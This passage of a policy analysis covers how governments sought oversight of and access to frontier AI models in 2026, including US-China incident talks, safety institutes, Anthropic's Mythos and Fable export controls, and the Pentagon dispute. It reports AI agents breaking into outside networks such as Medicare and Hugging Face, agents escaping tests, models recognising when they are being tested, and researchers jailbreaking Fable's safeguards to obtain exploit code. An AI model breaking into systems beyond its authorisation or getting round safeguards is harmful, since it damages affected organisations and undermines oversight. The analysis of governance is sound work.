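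The hardest part will be enforcing Australia's rules on companies that train their models abroad. Australia can threaten to keep a company such as OpenAI out of its market, but it can't easily inspect the company's offices in San Francisco. The committee suggested that these developers could meet the evaluation requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. If that meant accepting the American centre's tests, Australia would depend on an adviser that reports to the White House and has orders to resist excessive foreign regulation.

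The Australian government has also ordered a stocktake of its computer systems by March 2027 to find settings that an AI agent could exploit, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. The stocktake would help against agents from any developer, including developers that ignore Australian law.

### A step towards binding rules, or a substitute?

Supporters of voluntary access can argue that it prepares a government to regulate. Officials learn how to test models, companies get used to working with them, and a later law can make the practice mandatory. Australia's plan gives its existing institute this kind of role. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report break-ins by their agents, and acknowledged that such reporting was currently voluntary. In the United States, members of Congress have proposed writing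 the testing centre into law. Jay Obernolte, who sponsors one such bill, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That is about ten times its present budget.

Hatheway is much more sceptical. In her view, reviewing a model is not meaningful oversight if the review has no consequences, and safety should not depend on who the chief executive is. Voluntary testing can make a law less likely, because a government can point to 40 evaluations when asked what it is doing about AI. Companies also gain a reputation for openness without giving up control over any decisions.

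The American record mostly supports her. More than two years after the first agreements, the centre still can't compel a developer to do anything, and in September Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". But it is hard to show that the agreements delayed a law. This administration came to office opposed to most AI regulation, so without the agreements there might have been no testing.

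Australia moved towards binding rules, but its own access to models played little part in that. Its AI Safety Institute was less than a year old and heard about the break-in nine days after OpenAI's email. The government was already planning AI legislation, and a public failure of voluntary disclosure greatly strengthened the case for including compulsory reporting. The American nuclear industry's inspections also began after an accident, so governments and companies may not accept stricter rules until an accident happens.

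Advisory access seems to matter more for the quality of a law than for whether a government passes one. Legislators who want to require independent evaluation need people who have evaluated a frontier model and know what access that required. Australia's bill, once published, will make it clearer whether advisory access there has been a step toward binding rules or a substitute for them. The voluntary period will have been useful preparation if the companies that welcomed compulsory reporting in October support short deadlines and evaluators who answer to the government. If they instead cite their own embedded evaluators as a reason to omit those provisions, Hatheway's argument will hold for Australia too.

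## What do governments tell one another about AI risks?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but by mid-November the warning system was not yet working. Other governments test models together, sponsor a joint scientific report and sign declarations with developers. No government or company has publicly changed a decision about a particular model because of any of these arrangements.

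The United States and China are each both a holder, with companies that build powerful models, and an outsider, with no say over the other country's models.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

After President Trump visited Beijing in May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. In September, just before President Xi Jinping came to Washington, the two sides discussed a way to flag AI incidents that threaten national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers.

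Presidents Trump and Xi approved a dialogue and an incident channel at their summit, and each government published its own short account. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that the dialogue would cover AI's risks and benefits and that its next round would be in November. The White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) lists the same two items in nearly the same words.

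The American and Chinese accounts differ on what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American side's phrase, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*, and its own statements still refer to AI. This disagreement is harmless in itself, but the two governments will also need to agree on what counts as an "incident", which is harder than agreeing on a name.

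China and the United States also seem to disagree about which meeting counts as their first AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry said it took place during the trade talks just before the summit (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). But Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* cites the US administration as saying it would be in November.

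Each side wants something different from the dialogue. The Chinese spokesman presented it as part of global AI governance, in which Beijing wants the United Nations to play the central role. Bessent said future discussions could cover how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. These are sensible subjects for rivals to start with, because an escaped agent or a terrorist with a pathogen could hurt either country.

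### What happened in November

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that he expected the US and China to use their next meeting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". He also repeated that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents.

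China's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing or human judgement, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted. So Bessent was describing what the United States wanted to discuss, and perhaps what China had accepted in private. "Best practices" could mean anything from routine advice to sensitive methods for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought cooperation might begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information.

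The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, and the United States had not yet published its own account. The governments had not announced a separate date for the AI dialogue, and English-language coverage of the summit did not mention a separate session. The November exchange may therefore have consisted only of what the presidents and their aides said about AI that afternoon.

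The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI. This was a change of tone, because he had previously argued that regulation would hold back American companies and help China. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

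The same day, Bessent told CNBC of a more specific agreement between the two sides that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. President Biden and Xi had affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new agreement would extend that understanding to other kinds of attack.

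VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks included the military agreement. The agreement is known only from one participant's spoken summary of a private conversation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance. The governments would also have to decide which operations count as major. An officer who looks at each target a machine suggests for two seconds and approves them all is still "involved" in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations in this way.

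### Who would answer, and what would they say?

The incident channel is the most concrete part of what the two countries agreed. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed it in September. In mid-November, a Reuters report relayed in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) said the channel was not yet operating and the two sides had relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

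Direct contact between officials can work well if they know each other and have a day or two to talk. It works poorly for an urgent technical warning at night, and it may lapse when one of them leaves office. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked who would be the contact on each side and whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of notice each side would give.

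Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, worried about AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that such a break-in was not a deliberate attack. This problem would arise if, for example, an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into the computers of a Chinese electricity company.

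The American company has to notice the incident first, and OpenAI was slow to do so after the Medicare break-in. A line of communication between two governments can pass on a warning only if one of them has received it, so it depends on domestic rules that make companies look for such incidents and report them quickly.

Somebody in Washington then has to decide whether the break-in is serious enough to report. If only break-ins that cause damage are reported, the warning comes after the power has gone out. If all unauthorised access is reported, officials could face a stream of minor alerts and start to ignore them. US officials might also be tempted to stay silent, because warning China means admitting that an American company broke into a Chinese network, and the Chinese may not have noticed.

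The Chinese official who takes the call has to decide whether to believe the warning. A government that had attacked the electricity company deliberately would also say it was an accident. The warning would be more convincing if it included details Chinese engineers could check against their own records, such as when the agent entered, which addresses it came from and which access keys it used. Those details could also expose a flaw that hasn't been repaired, but a rival that is also the victim needs them before the repair is finished.

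The public statements also leave out what should happen after the call. China might expect the company to shut the agent down and prove it. The United States might expect China not to retaliate while the two sides investigate. Unless they agree on this in advance, each could take the other's normal response as a sign of bad faith.

The channel is still worth pursuing despite these problems. Even a vague warning might delay retaliation by a few hours, and it would take little effort to provide. But a phone number will help much less than an agreed list of what the caller has to report.

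### What the two navies' talks suggest

Under an agreement signed in 1998, American and Chinese military officers meet regularly to discuss how to prevent accidents when their ships and aircraft come close to each other. Neither side gets a say over where the other sends its ships and aircraft. Like the proposed AI channel, the meetings aim to keep an accident from turning into a conflict.

China suspended these meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then US House speaker, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. They resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

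China suspended the talks to show its anger about Taiwan, not because of how well they worked. Suspending them was easy because neither side had given up anything the other could keep. China also held large military exercises around Taiwan after the visit, so the navies lost their safety talks just when a collision was more likely and would have been more dangerous.

An advisory channel between rivals can disappear in a crisis it was meant to help with. Scientific exchanges with China's nuclear weapons laboratories similarly ended in 1999, after allegations of spying. An AI channel would face the same risk, since a country that wants to protest about Taiwan could also stop answering AI warnings.

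But the maritime consultations are meetings, not an emergency line, so their suspension doesn't prove that governments would stop using an incident channel. A government loses little in the first few months after cancelling a conference, but it could be hurt the same day if it refused a warning about an AI agent inside its own power grid. I expect that either China or the United States would keep listening to warnings after it had stopped giving them.

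Some results of earlier meetings can also outlast a suspension. The two militaries have written rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air, and crews can follow these whether or not their superiors are talking. An agreed warning form and definition of an incident would be similarly useful for AI, because an official could send the form by any route that was still open.

The talks have held up better during the dispute over technology. On 15 November 2026 the US State Department announced a declaration with nine partner countries on protecting AI supply chains and stopping the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. The next day the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. The US and Chinese militaries nevertheless met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, reviewed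 how well they had followed their rules of behaviour and agreed on topics for 2027, as Global Times (2026) reported.

The militaries are also adding lines of contact. At the September summit the governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. If an AI agent broke into a military network, both this group and the new AI channel would have reason to discuss it, and they could send different messages about the incident.

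Another weakness of the AI dialogue is that it grew out of trade talks. China's commerce ministry described the first AI session as part of the trade consultations and said follow-up would continue there. The trade truce between the two countries comes up for renewal on 10 January 2027. If it collapsed, the AI dialogue could stop along with the tariff talks, even though the danger from escaped agents would be unchanged. But both governments have strong commercial reasons to keep the trade talks going, and a separate AI forum might get less attention from ministers.

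Cui Fan, a professor of international trade in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage risks with China while keeping its technological lead (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). Bessent said much the same when he insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. China has so far accepted this combination, but it may become less willing to do so if it decides that safety talks mainly help the United States stay ahead.

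### Governments that test together

The United States and its allies have a more technical arrangement. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were government testing bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that, like the American centre's, leaves out "safety".

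The members mostly exchange methods. In their first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers assessed Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, its tendency to make things up and its ability in several languages. A later exercise, led by Singapore, tested models from Mistral and Google in ten languages and found that safeguards were on average slightly weaker outside English. Another, in 2025, examined agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud.

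This work is useful to governments with few testers of their own. An institute in Kenya can check whether a model refuses dangerous requests in Swahili, which a developer in California may never have tried. Other members can then learn how it ran the test. The institutes publish their main findings, so developers and competing governments can use them too.

But the first two exercises used models whose weights anyone could already download, so the results could improve later models and tests but came too late to affect the release of the models tested. American and British testers see unreleased models under separate agreements with developers. Membership of the network does not give other members the same access, and they may not be able to use a model even after its release, as the American export controls on Mythos and Fable showed.

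The network may gain a bigger role if Australia accepts member institutes' tests of foreign models, as its parliamentary committee suggested. An institute's finding could then determine whether a company was complying with Australian law, so the members would have to agree much more precisely on what a valid test is.

### Advice without recommendations

The International AI Safety Report began at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads about 100 experts who review published research on what advanced AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 30 countries, including China, nominated members to an advisory panel that comments on the drafts.

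The experts deliberately make no policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can support the same description of the evidence. For example, ministers in Beijing and Paris can both accept that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, but draw opposite conclusions about what the law should require.

The report is public and relies on what companies and researchers have already published, so it contains little that a developer wanted to keep secret. That makes it better for correcting misunderstandings than for giving warnings. The second edition came out five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and a yearly review could not have told governments about the attack while it was happening. The team has issued shorter updates between editions, which help the report keep up with research but don't help in emergencies.

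The report makes no recommendations, so governments cannot visibly follow or reject it, and even a strong influence on their decisions would be hard to detect. Officials who read it may still ask developers better questions, and legislators can cite it without relying on a company's own claims.

### The Paris call

The newest arrangement includes companies as well as governments. In November 2026 Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" along with ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The companies promised to allow some independent testing of their models, to give early warnings and to shut systems down when something goes wrong, according to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site. The signatories also agreed to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of frontier models and to develop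 common technical standards.

The American and Chinese governments did not sign the call, and neither did Google or Meta. Britain, which has one of the most capable testing institutes, was not among the first six countries to sign. The call remains open to others.

Cohere signed the declaration even though its chief executive had called the leading American developers a cartel. He seems to object less to a declaration that governments and smaller companies can join than to rules written by three of his largest competitors. He may also have found the declaration easy to sign because its promises are general and BetaKit could not say how anyone would enforce them.

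The promise of early warnings is probably the most valuable one for the governments. OpenAI warned Australia late, and a commitment to do better would matter if it included a deadline and a named recipient. Without these, a company can still choose which of the six governments to tell, how much to say and how long to wait. It is also unclear whether a government that receives a warning may pass it on to a country that has not signed, where the affected computers might be.

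The signatory governments have some influence over companies based in their own countries, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. They have much less over OpenAI and Anthropic, whose government did not sign. If either company broke its promise, the six countries could complain, stop buying its products or pass their own laws. The first real test will come when a signatory company has an embarrassing incident in a country that would not otherwise have found out about it.

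## What happens when outsiders demand fuller access to AI?

In 2026 several governments wanted more from Anthropic than briefings and test results. American allies wanted to use Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without some of the company's restrictions. The allies received limited access, which the US government interrupted in June. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand, and the Pentagon barred the company's products from military work.

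### Which allies got Mythos?

Anthropic first showed Mythos in April but considered it too dangerous for general release, because someone who finds a flaw in a program can exploit the flaw as well as fix it. Only about 50 organisations, most of them American, received access. Under Project Glasswing, they use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. By Anthropic's count, these first partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to Bug.hr's *Anthropic proširuje pristup modelu Mythos, dolazi i u Europu*.

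Banks, regulators and governments elsewhere depend on much of the same software. Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos* reports that many of them asked for access to Mythos or for briefings on what it had found. A briefing would have been ordinary consultation, but using the model is fuller access, because an organisation that can run Mythos on its own software doesn't have to wait for Anthropic to tell it about a flaw. Nobody seems to have asked for the model's weights or for a say in Anthropic's decisions.

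Anthropic could not decide on these requests alone. In April it proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, and the White House objected on security grounds, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. Some officials also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them without slowing the government's own use of the model. HWSW's *Az EU is hozzáférhet az Anthropic Mythoshoz* adds that the company needed special permission from Washington to give the European Union access.

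In early June Anthropic announced that it would extend Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Business Standard, citing the Financial Times, named India, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and eight European countries. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were also on the list. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic, so South Korea's places went to companies such as Samsung and SK Telecom. South Korea's government had no obvious way to learn what those companies found except by asking them.

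ENISA had to wait until September for access to Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic offered the agency access in late May, after EU lobbying that included a visit to San Francisco by European Commission officials. The two sides then spent months arguing over what kind of access and how much, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The American restrictions in June added to the delay. By the time ENISA began testing Mythos 5, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which it did not give to the agency.

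| Outsider | What it wanted | Position in mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) | To test models before release | Tested the original Mythos but not Mythos 5.1 |
| ENISA | To test the model | Testing Mythos 5, without access to 5.1 |
| Other foreign institutions | To find flaws in their own software | Admitted in June, then left in limbo by the export controls |
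| Approved US organisations | To find flaws in their own software | Using Mythos 5 again since late June |

The position of AISI, the British institute, worsened the most. It had been the only known group outside the United States with access to Mythos, and its tests in April showed that the model could carry out attacks that would take experts days. But it did not get Mythos 5.1 before release. A British government source told the Financial Times that national security officials feared this was a sign of things to come, according to ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026). One missed model does not establish a trend, and Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. Still, AISI had done what an adviser is supposed to do, and its good record did not entitle it to access to the next model.

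### The June export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both, inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known time the US has used export controls on a particular frontier model.

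The order applied equally to British government testers and Chinese intelligence officers. It took effect immediately, so allies had no time to comment. NATO's nuclear guidelines had at least provided for consultation if time and circumstances permitted.

The government's letter did not give specific reasons, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later learned that the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found prompts that got round Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

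Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could also find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though other researchers could check it. If the result is right, the Amazon report showed a gap in Fable's safeguards but no new danger to the public.

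American officials may have had a better reason for the order, since they were reportedly also worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. Cutting off a hostile group quickly would make sense, but the government has not published any evidence, and an order covering every foreigner was a very broad way to do it.

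The shutdown was also incomplete. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that some early testers, including the security firms Dragos and Cisco, kept the older preview of Mythos, while ENISA was cut off. Constantin concluded that who kept access depended on the wording of the export rule rather than on who deserved it.

### How the suspension ended

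On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions. A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, also exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic from needing an export licence. Organisations not on the approved list still needed a licence, according to ARY News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026).

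OpenAI said it was delaying the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limiting access to a small group of partners whose details officials had seen. Sam Altman called extensive safety testing reasonable but objected to "the government picking the customers". John Coleman, a lawyer at a free speech organisation, complained that nobody knew how officials had chosen the approved companies. Foreign governments had more reason to complain because they were not eligible for the list.

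The government lifted the remaining export controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to customers around the world the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

Anthropic also promised the government more access in future:

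- Officials will get its most capable models early, together with their safeguards, and can test both before release.
- Anthropic will assign technical staff to work with the government's testers.
- It will notify the government when it finds a serious jailbreak or pattern of misuse.
- It will set aside computing power for government testing and research.

These promises go further than the voluntary testing agreements of May, but Anthropic still decides whether to release a model. The company is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A shared scale could have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether a finding was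 minor or alarming.

The existing advisory arrangements did not prevent the crisis. The US government and AISI had tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release, as part of an effort that Anthropic says took thousands of hours. The order bypassed that work. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was more useful afterwards, when it tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says its researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but CAISI has not published that judgement.

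Pressure from the US government therefore led to more consultation with it, but the allies were not part of the settlement. When Fable came back, Anthropic and the government were still discussing when Anthropic's international Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a law set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. The company may also have had commercial reasons for settling quickly. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry if officials could turn off its models whenever they liked.

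### What the Pentagon wanted

The Pentagon could already use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, under a $200 million contract from July 2025, but it wanted to decide what it could use the models for. Its negotiators asked for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person making the decision.

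Amodei explained the refusal on 26 February. He argued that AI could assemble scattered, legally available data into a detailed profile of almost anyone, and that the law had not caught up with this. He also thought current models were too unreliable to run autonomous weapons. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *The Pentagon called Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned it*, Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. The Pentagon found Anthropic's definitions of the forbidden uses "nebulous" and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defence.

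The Pentagon has a serious argument that elected officials and the courts are supposed to decide what the armed forces may do, and that a private company takes part of that decision for itself when it writes its own limits into a military tool. Anthropic can reply that any supplier may refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, and that the Pentagon could have bought a different product.

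A day after Amodei's statement, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This label lets the department exclude a supplier from its contracts and stop other contractors from using that supplier's products in their work for the department. Hegseth issued the formal determination on 3 March, under two laws. Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

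### Two courts, two answers

In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled against the government under one of the laws. She found that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising them and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

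The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that act by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that the majority did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but read the act as not requiring one. The government cited an agency where Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions, and a possible military operation that Anthropic had said would break its terms of use. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear a refusal during active operations, when lives might depend on the model.

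Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe, she thought the 2018 act required the same kind of malicious intent as the other law did. In her view, "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not grounds for a ban.

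In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, supported the request. They argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before completing the review that the act requires, and that AI developers would avoid building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a ban (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broad legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with no decision yet announced, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably rehear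 the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other agencies can still buy from Anthropic, and the Energy and Treasury departments were among those that wanted to use Mythos to look for weaknesses in the power grid and the financial system.

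Anthropic kept both of its limits, and the Pentagon got no new uses and gave up a tool it had valued. No advisory body was responsible for settling this kind of dispute. The testing agreements with the Commerce Department cover what a model can do, but not who decides its military uses. Joint research on reliability might have narrowed the disagreement over weapons, but it would not have narrowed the one over surveillance, because Anthropic's objection there would be stronger if the model worked perfectly.

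The Pentagon used its power as a large customer to punish an AI developer. West Germany and South Korea had no comparable power over the United States when they wanted more than consultation.

### A joint project with an American majority

People who think consultation gives outsiders too little have proposed letting outsiders own part of the technology. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, 2025) looks at an organisation that did this for communications satellites. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

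The United States and its partners set up Intelsat in 1964 to build and run a global satellite system. Members received votes in proportion to their investment. Comsat, the company that represented the United States, began with 61%. New members could reduce this share, but only to just over half. Some important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points of votes on top of Comsat's, so the other members could block those decisions together, but they could never outvote Comsat.

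An AI version would pool money, computing power and researchers from several countries in one project. The United States would hold a majority of the weighted votes, and its partners would share in the profits, use the resulting models and vote on how to build and release them.

The best case for this is that it gives both sides something that advice does not. Allies would have rights that an official in Washington could not quickly withdraw, plus the power to block decisions on a few agreed questions if the rules copied Intelsat's. The United States would keep the final say on most matters, share the cost, and give countries that make essential chips and chip-making equipment a reason to stay on its side. Intelsat also became less American over time. Its permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped each member at 40% of the votes.

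The main objection is that the United States has little reason to agree. A satellite system needed ground stations in other countries, but an American model already works without foreign partners. American companies own the leading models, so the government would also have to buy them out or persuade them to join. A president who knows Intelsat's history might also expect the United States to lose its majority eventually.

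Allies may see a permanent minority vote as consultation they have to pay for. A minority shareholder in an AI project could help fund a model it had no power to switch on, much as the crews of the proposed NATO fleet could not have fired their own missiles. The voting rules would also need to bind the American government outside the project. If it could still impose export controls on the project's models, a board vote would have been worth very little on 12 June.

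### A model built by middle powers

Countries such as France, Germany, Canada, Japan and South Korea are rich and have good researchers, but none is likely to match the United States or China on its own. They could build a frontier model together. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated in a 2025 plan for a European-led "CERN for AI" that the first three years would cost about €30 billion to €35 billion. The name refers to the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries have run together since the 1950s.

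If outsiders succeeded in building a model of their own, no American order could directly switch it off, and their own institutes could test it at any stage without asking a company for permission. Even a model somewhat behind the best would improve their position in negotiations, because they would lose less if Anthropic or the US government refused them access.

Satellites again provide a precedent. In the 1970s the United States agreed to launch the Franco-German Symphonie satellites only if they did not compete commercially with Intelsat. The episode strengthened European support for an independent rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. Europe has been able to launch its own large satellites for most of the time since.

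But rockets changed slowly enough for Europe to catch up. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it expected many companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, according to Bug.hr. Governments might need that long just to agree on a site for the data centre. By the time the project produced its first model, the capability its members wanted in 2026 could be widely available, and the leading American companies would have moved on to better models. The cost estimate, from early 2025, could easily be too low, because the project would have to keep paying for new models to stay at the frontier.

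The project would also probably depend on chips designed in the United States, whose export Washington already controls. That would give American officials a way to stop it, though a slower one. The project would add another developer to the race and another set of dangerous weights that someone could steal, which is a drawback for anyone who wants access for safety reasons.

Middle powers could do part of this much more cheaply by adapting models whose weights anyone can download, although these lag behind the best closed ones. They might be good enough for many public services, but a country that relies on them to find software flaws is exposed to attackers who have newer models.

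### Access by contract

A government could instead buy guaranteed access from a developer. The contract could promise each new model on the same day American customers get it, a fixed amount of computing power and several weeks' notice before any interruption, with penalties for breaking these terms. It could also give the government's testers access to a model before release.

Demanding fuller access is the quickest proposal and requires the fewest resources from the outsider. It directly addresses the problem ENISA had when it spent months negotiating the scope of its access and then received a version that was already out of date. A contractual right to the next model would also have put AISI in a stronger position than a good working relationship.

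A contract can't guarantee access to AI if the company's government may forbid it. Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on the day the order arrived, and no clause in a customer's contract would have let it do otherwise. A penalty clause would have compensated a foreign hospital for the interruption, but it wouldn't have helped the hospital find flaws in its network. Contracts also leave room for disputes about how AI may be used, as happened after the Pentagon signed one worth $200 million.

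An outsider therefore needs a promise from the developer's government as well. Officials can write narrow exemptions, as Lutnick's letter did when it freed foreign employees of approved organisations from licensing. The United States could give named allied agencies the same standing exemption and agree to consult them before suspending it. A later administration might still withdraw the exemption, but doing so would mean breaking a specific commitment to an ally, which is harder than leaving that ally off a list.

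Allies with something to trade would get the best terms. The Netherlands makes equipment that advanced chip factories can't run without, and Japan and South Korea supply other essential parts. India and Kenya have less of this kind to offer, so a system of bilateral contracts would probably leave the countries with the weakest cyber defences among the last to get fuller access.

### The case for giving no more than consultation

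A careful holder can object to all three proposals because each organisation with access to a model like Mythos adds employees who might misuse it, passwords that might be stolen and computers that might be hacked. A single competent attacker with the model could do a great deal of damage. Anthropic was investigating possible unauthorised access to Mythos in April, when only about 50 organisations had it, and by June officials were worried about the group linked to China.

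Sharing decisions also risks delaying an urgent shutdown. Anthropic switched off two models within hours, even though it disagreed with the reason for doing so. A board of ten governments might take days to stop a model that was causing harm, especially if one of them depended on it for its hospitals or army.

On this view, the holder of an AI model should share what makes others safer and keep the rest. For example, Anthropic could itself run Mythos on foreign software and tell the owners which flaws to repair. The owners would get much of the benefit without any increase in the number of people who could use the model as a weapon.

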